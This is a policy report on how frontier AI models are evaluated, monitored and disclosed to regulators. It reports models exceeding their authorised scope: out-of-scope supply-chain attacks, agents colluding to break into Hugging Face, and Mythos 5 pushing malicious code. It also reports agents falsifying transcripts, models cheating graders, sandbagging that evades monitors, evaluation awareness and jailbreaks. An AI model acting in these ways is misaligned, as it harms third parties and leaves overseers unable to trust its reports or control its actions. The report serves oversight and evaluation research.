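Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI also tested whether the model would stay within its instructions. The institute gave it security tasks in a simulation, with the model's cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate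 security reviews. The model still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets after the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the task explicitly to listed local systems.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. UK AISI considers it "possible" that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

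OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, suggested that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI recorded about half as many serious flags for misaligned behaviour for Astra as for Sol. In another test, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may behave better in routine coding and worse in a difficult hacking task with an attractive way around the rules. But a reader who saw only the company's results would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol. OpenAI described the outside findings in its system card but not in its launch announcement.

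### Chinese models, tested without permission

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall, especially in software engineering and cyber tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

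Because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, nobody could limit CAISI's attempts to test them or withdraw its access. But testers cannot learn from weights alone how a developer monitors its models or what it is training next, and they get the weights only on release. CAISI is also part of a department that promotes American industry, so readers have reason to want a second opinion.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. In a separate study, AISI found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

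If the shorter gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during that year. Tests of closed American models therefore also give officials some warning about open-weight models, which no company can withdraw after release.

### METR's look at internal models

In February and March 2026, METR studied AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, including their most capable models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

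METR was judging what could happen and did not report finding such a deployment. It also described the exercise as a pilot. But an official could not have reached METR's conclusion by testing public products, because it depended on the permissions the companies gave their agents and how the companies monitored them. Four months later, agents at OpenAI did something similar.

### The intrusions of 2026

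On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started a large cyber evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. Some had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. That evening they began to exchange messages through shared company software, and on 11 July they started attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

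Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during evaluations dating back to April, and it later reported a fourth case. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. It found no other cases as serious, though it was relying on Claude to detect Claude's own misconduct.

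UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in the institute's own tests. AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm.

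The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI, but the alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

The software developer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because UK AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. The institute accepts that its choices helped cause the incident. It had also misconfigured some prompts, so agents wrongly concluded that they could not finish the task within its limits. But in other runs, agents exceeded those limits despite having the instructions they needed. OpenAI says the prompt had listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack. The incident is weak evidence of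 how these models behave in ordinary use, but it shows that a tester can cause the kind of harm it is looking for.

A government has also learned about a frontier model's behaviour by being the victim of it. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

### What investigators could see at OpenAI

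Hugging Face's records could show what the intruders had done to its systems, but not why. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, investigate the reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning, and in more than 70,000 messages and files.

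About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring software worked, so that they could pass impossible tasks, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but took part anyway. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only on a small scale. Outsiders would not have learned any of this by querying the released model.

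Repeated access mattered too. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit at the end of July, then invited the investigators back twice in August and gave them broader data after they pointed out gaps. Until the third visit, the investigators mistook a leading agent's name for that of a project phase. If they had visited only once, they might have published that error in their report.

OpenAI still decided what the investigation covered. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that followed them, and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning in the public report, although the private report had more than 100. The investigators wrote that they had noted any other redactions important to their conclusions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents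 that they called "often-unreliable".

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next accident, and that this pressure influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. A legal right to investigate would remove most of this pressure.

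METR has since said that a full investigation should identify the models, conditions and safeguards involved, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's repairs would address those causes. The Decoder reports that METR expects this to take weeks or months. Six days at OpenAI were enough to answer many of the questions about what happened, but the rules of the visit prevented an assessment of the repairs.

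### Which reporting rules would have applied?

The findings from OpenAI's offices also affect whether California's SB 53 required the company to report the Hugging Face intrusion. That depends on the law's category for models that deceive their own developer. The falsified transcripts are evidence of such deception, so they strengthen the case that the law applied. But only OpenAI and the people it invited could read the transcripts, so California's officials would have depended on the company to tell them about the falsification that might have required it to report.

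The EU's position depends partly on which model took which actions. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal model it has not released. The AI Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market might cover the internal model but not Sol. Officials would need the transcripts to separate the two models' actions.

Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, which matters even more in Anthropic's cases than in OpenAI's. If Anthropic discovered the April intrusion only in July, even a rule requiring reports within 24 hours would not have required one until about three months after the intrusion.

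No rule in force clearly required anyone to report the British incident. SB 53 and the EU's Code impose duties on developers, but UK AISI, a government body, was running the models. Mythos 5 had tried to deceive a software project's maintainer rather than its own developer, and had caused no known harm. UK AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, and then published its report voluntarily.

### Findings that changed something

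The best-documented repair followed tests of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI received early access in 2025, then continued testing after release and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI product that customers were already using, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Early access had helped the testers understand the system. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless, but it then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

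UK AISI also worked with OpenAI to test safeguards against biological misuse. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some by changing its software or retraining its classifiers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported similar work with both institutes. It fixed several individual weaknesses, and after the testers found a general way around its safeguards, it restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that method.

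Such repairs may have helped make models harder to misuse. The time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any harmful request, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement. But developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, and the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In February 2026 it introduced an automated way to defeat even the best-defended systems.

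After the July incident, UK AISI changed its practice so that it must justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. It ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

There is much less evidence that an outside finding has delayed a release. OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August because of its own internal evaluations. For two weeks that month, it also paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment, as it later confirmed. It announced the pause on 18 August, eight days before the METR and Redwood investigators published their report. The investigators had given OpenAI private reports earlier, and those reports may have influenced what it did next. Anthropic had already restricted access to Mythos Preview when UK AISI published its results in April, and no public evidence shows whether earlier private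 results contributed to that decision.

UK AISI's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra's out-of-scope attacks had no known effect on the model's release. The Zero Energy tests ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month with safeguards meant to block such attacks. It might have included those safeguards without the finding. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards. OpenAI did not say that the test had led to any of them.

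The result changed the British government's advice. About two weeks after the model's release, the NCSC told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date, disconnect systems that do not need the internet, and fix flaws in exposed systems within hours. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, conceded that none of this advice was new but said it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

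METR's conclusion about rogue deployments has had no known effect on any of the four companies it studied.

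## How far can evaluation results be trusted?

Britain's NCSC could act on the Zero Energy tests because one verified success is enough to prove that a model has a capability. If both Astra models had failed, officials would have learned much less, because a failure shows only that a particular tester, with particular tools and a limited number of attempts, did not bring the capability out. Another tester with better tools might have succeeded a week later.

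Regulators often need to know that a capability is absent. The NSA's director has to decide that some models are not "covered", and a company's Model Report for the EU has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a developer argues that a capability is absent. OpenAI classes a model as Critical in biology if, among other things, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company tests for this indirectly, using simpler tasks that it thinks such a model would do well, such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein's function.

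Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tasks, so OpenAI decided the model did not need Critical safeguards for biology. This reasoning fails if a model can be dangerous without doing well on these tasks, or if Astra could have scored higher than it did. The thresholds are uncertain too. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

### Small samples

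Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. Luck can strongly affect a result based on so few attempts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 7 to 65 per cent. The later version succeeded in 6 of 10, but if the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. The later version's success on a second network is better evidence of progress.

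The table gives intervals for some published results. Where every run had the same outcome, it gives a one-sided 95 per cent limit. The last four rows are findings by UK AISI and Apollo Research that OpenAI included in the system card.

| Result | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) takes over The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% to 100% |
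| Astra attacks outside targets; rules do not mention internet access | 60 of 499 | 9% to 15% |
| Astra attacks outside targets; rules forbid internet access more explicitly | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |
| Astra falsifies data labels | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| Astra falsifies data labels; prompt explains the harm | 0 of 20,000 | 0% to 0.015% |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure is rarer than some rate p, a tester needs n clean runs, where

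(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Testers need 299 independent runs in which a behaviour never appears to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it occurs in less than 1 per cent of runs. Ten such runs exclude only rates above 26 per cent. Three hundred short conversations cost very little, but 300 runs of Zero Energy would cost about $129,000 at GPT-6 Astra's median price of $429 per run.

These calculations hold only if the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. Suppose a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.2. The 300 runs then provide as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 44, independent runs. If all 300 are clean, they rule out only failure rates above roughly 7 per cent. A tester who can do 300 runs therefore learns more by running 300 different scenarios once each than by repeating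 ten.

Apollo's 20,000 clean runs all used one simulated research task, so they provide little evidence about other tasks. Even on that task, the result is consistent with a model falsifying labels 150 times a day if it did the task a million times a day.

### Weak elicitation

A model can score below its ability because it refuses to answer, has poor tools or runs out of time. OpenAI describes its capability results as a "lower bound" for this reason.

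Refusals can lower a score enough to change a decision. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold that OpenAI took from experts' answers. Astra had declined to answer many of the questions fully, and when OpenAI counted all of these as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. This added 16 right answers to the original 38. The threshold was 48, so Astra would have reached it if it could have answered ten of those 16 questions correctly. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the cautious choice, though it thinks the test may now be too easy for models.

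Testing a version of a model that doesn't refuse is more informative than guessing what the model could do without refusals, but removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. On the protein-function task, Astra's "helpful-only" version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40, perhaps because the extra training that removed refusals also weakened the model's abilities somewhat.

Time limits can also hide an ability completely. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without their help, it took 29 hours to produce a working attack, against a target that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester with a 24-hour limit would have recorded a failure. Testers should therefore report how the score changed as they allowed more time or attempts. If it was still rising when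 they stopped, the final score is a poor estimate of what the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model may behave well because it picks up signs of being watched, or badly because it treats the scenario as a simulation with no real victims. UK AISI could not tell how much treating the scenario as a simulation affected Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks.

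The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a rise from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6 per cent. The three studies used different scenarios, so their figures don't form a single trend, but the rate rose within each.

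Counts of how often models mention being tested miss models that recognise a test without saying so. For this reason, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which found very few mentions in its own tests, treats its count as a lower limit.

Li and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, directly measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The newest model in each company's family of closed models scored highest.

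Li and colleagues also found that such measurements are easy to get wrong. Every model they asked was more likely to judge a transcript to be real use if Claude had written it, so the mix of transcripts can change which model appears most aware. Questions chosen because they worked well on one model sometimes did little better than chance on another. Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

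A model that recognises a test may still not change its behaviour. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reasoning about graders became more common across successive versions of OpenAI's o3, but those versions rarely recognised a test and then knowingly answered against the grader's stated preference. GPT-5.5 did this much more often, but only when the researchers put the grader's preference in the user's prompt.

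Making tests more realistic is the most practical remedy. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it to run ordinary tasks from the institute's work. They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked them to pick the simulated one. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time.

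The models could still pick out the scenarios that let them sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work and the task itself is suspicious. They found no sabotage by the four models they tested, but they warn that a model might wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work avoids part of this problem by starting from real tasks. OpenAI kept the earlier part of each conversation and had each model write only the next turn. Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent, so awareness might have explained the improvement. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being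 evaluated, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in OpenAI's own coding work, although it can't rule out awareness that neither model expressed.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could also fail it on purpose. To find out whether it could detect this, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, which would put a model below an 80 per cent threshold it would otherwise have exceeded. OpenAI then had a second model read Astra's reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI had also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught less than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's.

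On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they measure its ability to hide a failure rather than its inclination to do so. On the multiple-choice test, Astra did not hide what it was doing when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor.

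Testers can look for scores that are oddly low compared with a model's results on related tasks, or use fine-tuning to bring out a hidden ability. Neither check is conclusive, since a model could underperform on every related task, and fine-tuning may teach it an ability it didn't have before.

### Tests that models have outgrown

Tests also become less informative when a model scores near the maximum. On ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, so the result doesn't show how much harder a task it could manage. The score may also be inflated, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another it had learned in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

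METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain a result can be. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how METR treats the model's cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
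|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which understates what Sol can do if the model would have solved some of the tasks honestly had cheating been impossible. Counting cheating as success measures skill at finding loopholes, which might matter in a cyberattack but is not the skill METR wanted to measure. Discarding the attempts with cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

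To avoid this, testers have to keep writing harder tasks and keep them secret, but secrecy makes faults harder to find. OpenAI noticed from transcripts that some early versions of Astra had worked out part of the answer to a biology test from a variable name, "single_true", that the designers had left in the software. The Federation of American Scientists criticises the lack of outside checks, which would make similar mistakes in the NSA's classified cyber benchmark harder to catch.

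### The tested model and the released one

Outside testers usually work on a version that the developer is still changing. Apollo tested a "near-final" Astra, and Souly and colleagues tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The product can also change after release without any new training. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card on "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously. Tests on single requests may not predict what a model will do as an agent that is always running and has access to someone's accounts.

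Evaluators sometimes judge a new model partly from their assessment of an older one instead of repeating every test. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk partly because it was a small improvement on a model METR had already assessed, with no important changes to its architecture, training incentives or what it could access. This saves a lot of work, but the evaluator has to rely on the developer to disclose what has changed.

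Repeating the most important tests after release is a better safeguard. The tester can use an ordinary customer account to see what the public receives. But detecting a small change takes many runs. A tester needs nearly 600 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a failure rate has risen from 2 to 5 per cent.

Some evaluators also want to examine real conversations. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, since a sample can show how often a known problem occurs in practice but is a poor way to find a rare disaster in advance.

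### Choosing which results to report

A developer that runs many tests can mislead by publishing only the favourable results, even if those results are accurate. Suppose a developer compares a new model with its predecessor on 20 independent tests, and the two models are equally safe. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing an improvement by luck, the developer has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one favourable result.

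OpenAI's launch post for Astra featured the company's own test of whether the model would stay within its authorised target, but left out UK AISI's less flattering results. The company's test used two planted services in unusually difficult hacking tasks, and the system card warns that it provides "limited evidence" about other work. UK AISI's figures also need care, because the card reports 60 attacks in 499 runs (12 per cent), less than half the rate in the institute's own report. The two figures presumably cover different scenarios or definitions, so neither percentage is of much use without the conditions under which it was measured.

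Contracts can restrict what evaluators publish. METR discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about Sol's risks that relied on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

No agreed standard exists for reporting frontier evaluations. Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would record details such as the level and type of access the evaluators had. To guard against the errors described above, a report would also need to include:

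- the exact version tested, which safeguards were on, and what has changed since;
- the number of scenarios and attempts, with intervals;
- the time and money spent on elicitation, and whether scores were still rising;
- how the testers scored refusals and cheating;
- how often the model mentioned being tested;
- every test that the evaluators planned, including those they abandoned.

The last item works best if evaluators file the plan with a regulator before they start. Dated corrections also help. The public log in OpenAI's card, for example, shows that the company revised Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding a mistake in the set-up.

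### Looking inside the model

One way to catch a model cheating or recognising a test is to read its written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. When OpenAI released Astra, it said that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with Sol's, meaning that its reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Astra writes down less of its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. In one case, Astra was told not to think about a history question, and it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk before answering the question correctly.

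Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. UK AISI estimated that, working this way, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes and Sol can solve ones that take people 3.6 minutes, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. But in one test where OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy, just mentioning a monitor made it write less, and some successful attacks came with no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of these attacks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Actions reveal much less when a model deliberately underperforms, because its deliberate mistakes look like honest ones.

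Future designs may make reasoning even harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

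Activations offer evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. Researchers can compare activations during tests and ordinary use, find a pattern that distinguishes them, and suppress it while rerunning the test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other parts of the model, so testers need to compare the effect with that of suppressing an unrelated pattern.

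### Decisions that current results can support

An official can rely on an uncertain result if every plausible reading of it leads to the same decision. METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest, but METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that it was not far ahead of existing models. But OpenAI supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion depends on their accuracy.

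A test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability is strong enough to justify warning defenders, restricting access or requiring better safeguards. Testers have to check that the success was genuine, but if they failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperformed, then it is even more capable than the test showed. Comparisons between two models can be reliable when the same team runs the same tests on both in large numbers.

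Failing to find a capability is weaker evidence than finding one. It can support a release with safeguards and a date for new tests, especially if the model scored far below the threshold after testers tried hard to elicit the capability, but it can't justify removing the safeguards or treating later versions as safe. If a model scores just below a threshold, officials would do better to treat the threshold as crossed.

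Good behaviour in alignment tests is the weakest evidence of all. Apollo found very little misconduct by Astra, but said this was not substantial evidence either way because the model often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Until testers can distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour, release decisions have to rest mainly on controls that would limit the damage if the tests were wrong.

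## How can disclosure be squared with trade secrets, security and constitutional rights?

Officials have to see how a developer's controls work to judge whether they would limit the damage from a dangerous model. Thieves, attackers and competitors would also want that information, so a disclosure rule has to specify who receives each kind of information and what they may do with it. In the United States, the rule also has to survive a challenge in court.

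### What a developer risks by disclosing

A competitor that learns how a company chooses its training data or rewards its models can use the method without leaving an obvious trace in its own product. Release plans stay sensitive for a shorter time, but they can affect share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic may both soon sell shares to the public, and an official could then profit illegally from knowing that one of them was about to delay a model.

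The weights are the most valuable secret, but disclosure rarely requires a developer to hand them over, because testers can usually work on the developer's servers.

Disclosing test results can be dangerous. When Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, a full transcript could have given any reader a working attack until the maintainers issued a fix. Delaying disclosure is often enough to address this risk, because once users have installed the fix, attackers gain little from the transcript and defenders can learn from it.

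Companies can also use these risks as an excuse to withhold information. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes how developers may handle evidence of danger, from influencing what their staff research to controlling what people inside and outside the company see. Its policy options include weaker confidentiality protections. A regulator should at least ask what harm a disclosure would cause before accepting that a document is confidential.

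### Matching information to recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers vary what they disclose by recipient. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, but only governments would learn about training data, model design, planned runs and the location of data centres. Accident reports would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture, training methods and compute.

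Developers would receive other companies' reports only if they contributed their own. They could also pay a bond on joining and get it back in instalments as they reported in good faith. Competitors and experts might see reports without the company's name, to protect its reputation. However, the type of test could reveal which company it was, and readers would often guess correctly because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

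Kolt and colleagues concede that some information fits both groups, since a technique for aligning a model is a safeguard and may also make the model more capable. Their examples also pose a security risk, because developers would share evidence that a model can write malware or help someone make a pathogen, and the details could leak from any recipient. It would be safer to share the finding widely but limit who receives the method. The table applies this idea and adds two recipients, the public and classified agencies.

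| Information | Harm if it leaked | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, summary of test results, number of incidents | Embarrassment, perhaps lawsuits | Public |
| Training methods, planned runs, data-centre locations | Competitors copy the methods; thieves learn where to look | Regulator |
| Incident reports, near misses, detailed test scores | Lawsuits, some help to attackers | Regulator, vetted experts, other developers |
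| Working attacks, details of weapons tests, ways past safeguards | Attackers use them directly | Classified agency, and whoever has to fix the weakness |
| Model weights | Thieves get the model without safeguards | Nobody as a routine; testers use them on the developer's servers or in a secure facility |

Companies may speak less freely to one another if a regulator reads everything they write. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, therefore distinguishes ongoing exchanges of safety knowledge from incident reporting, and warns that confusing the two could produce rules that are hard to enforce. The distinction is useful as long as telling competitors about an accident does not excuse a company from reporting it to the regulator.

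Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting, or even from testing. Kolt and colleagues suggest a safe harbour that protects companies from liability arising from their participation. It should cover only the act of reporting, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for an accident by reporting it promptly.

### Keeping the government's copy secret

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified documents and confidential business information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that business information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal such information without legal authority.

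California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether a redaction was justified. The state's public-records law does not cover the incident reports or the confidential summaries of internal use.

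Under Executive Order 14409, a developer gives the government access subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block considers these protections critical for developers who fear public-records requests. But the order does not spell them out, and its closing provisions, as printed in the Federal Register, give companies no right they could enforce against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely largely on its contract with the agency.

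The government has also used the exemptions to withhold the rules of the scheme. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework in August 2026 and sued on 1 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 30 October that all 30 records it had found (60 pages) were exempt. The records included the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, and 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

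The office says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground for withholding the names but not the framework. For the framework, it cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal deliberations. The national security claim fits poorly with an earlier White House remark that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A judge could read the seven pages in private and order the release of any part that reveals no test or secret.

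Physical limits on access are often more dependable than legal ones. If officials read the most sensitive documents in a secure room at the company and take away only their notes, a hacker cannot steal the documents from a government server. But the officials have to return whenever they want to check a detail, and the company can see which documents interest them.

Testers may also leave government for a competitor of a company they have tested. Federal ethics law restricts how former officials lobby their old agencies, but does not generally stop them from taking such a job. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most contracts that would bar someone from working for a competitor, so a waiting period would probably need its own statute. A few months might be enough to protect release plans, which quickly go out of date. A wait of several years would protect training methods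 better but could deter many of the few qualified people from joining. Institutes can reduce the problem by limiting what each tester sees, since someone who scores hacking tests does not need to know how the company trained the model.

### Who decides what evaluators publish?

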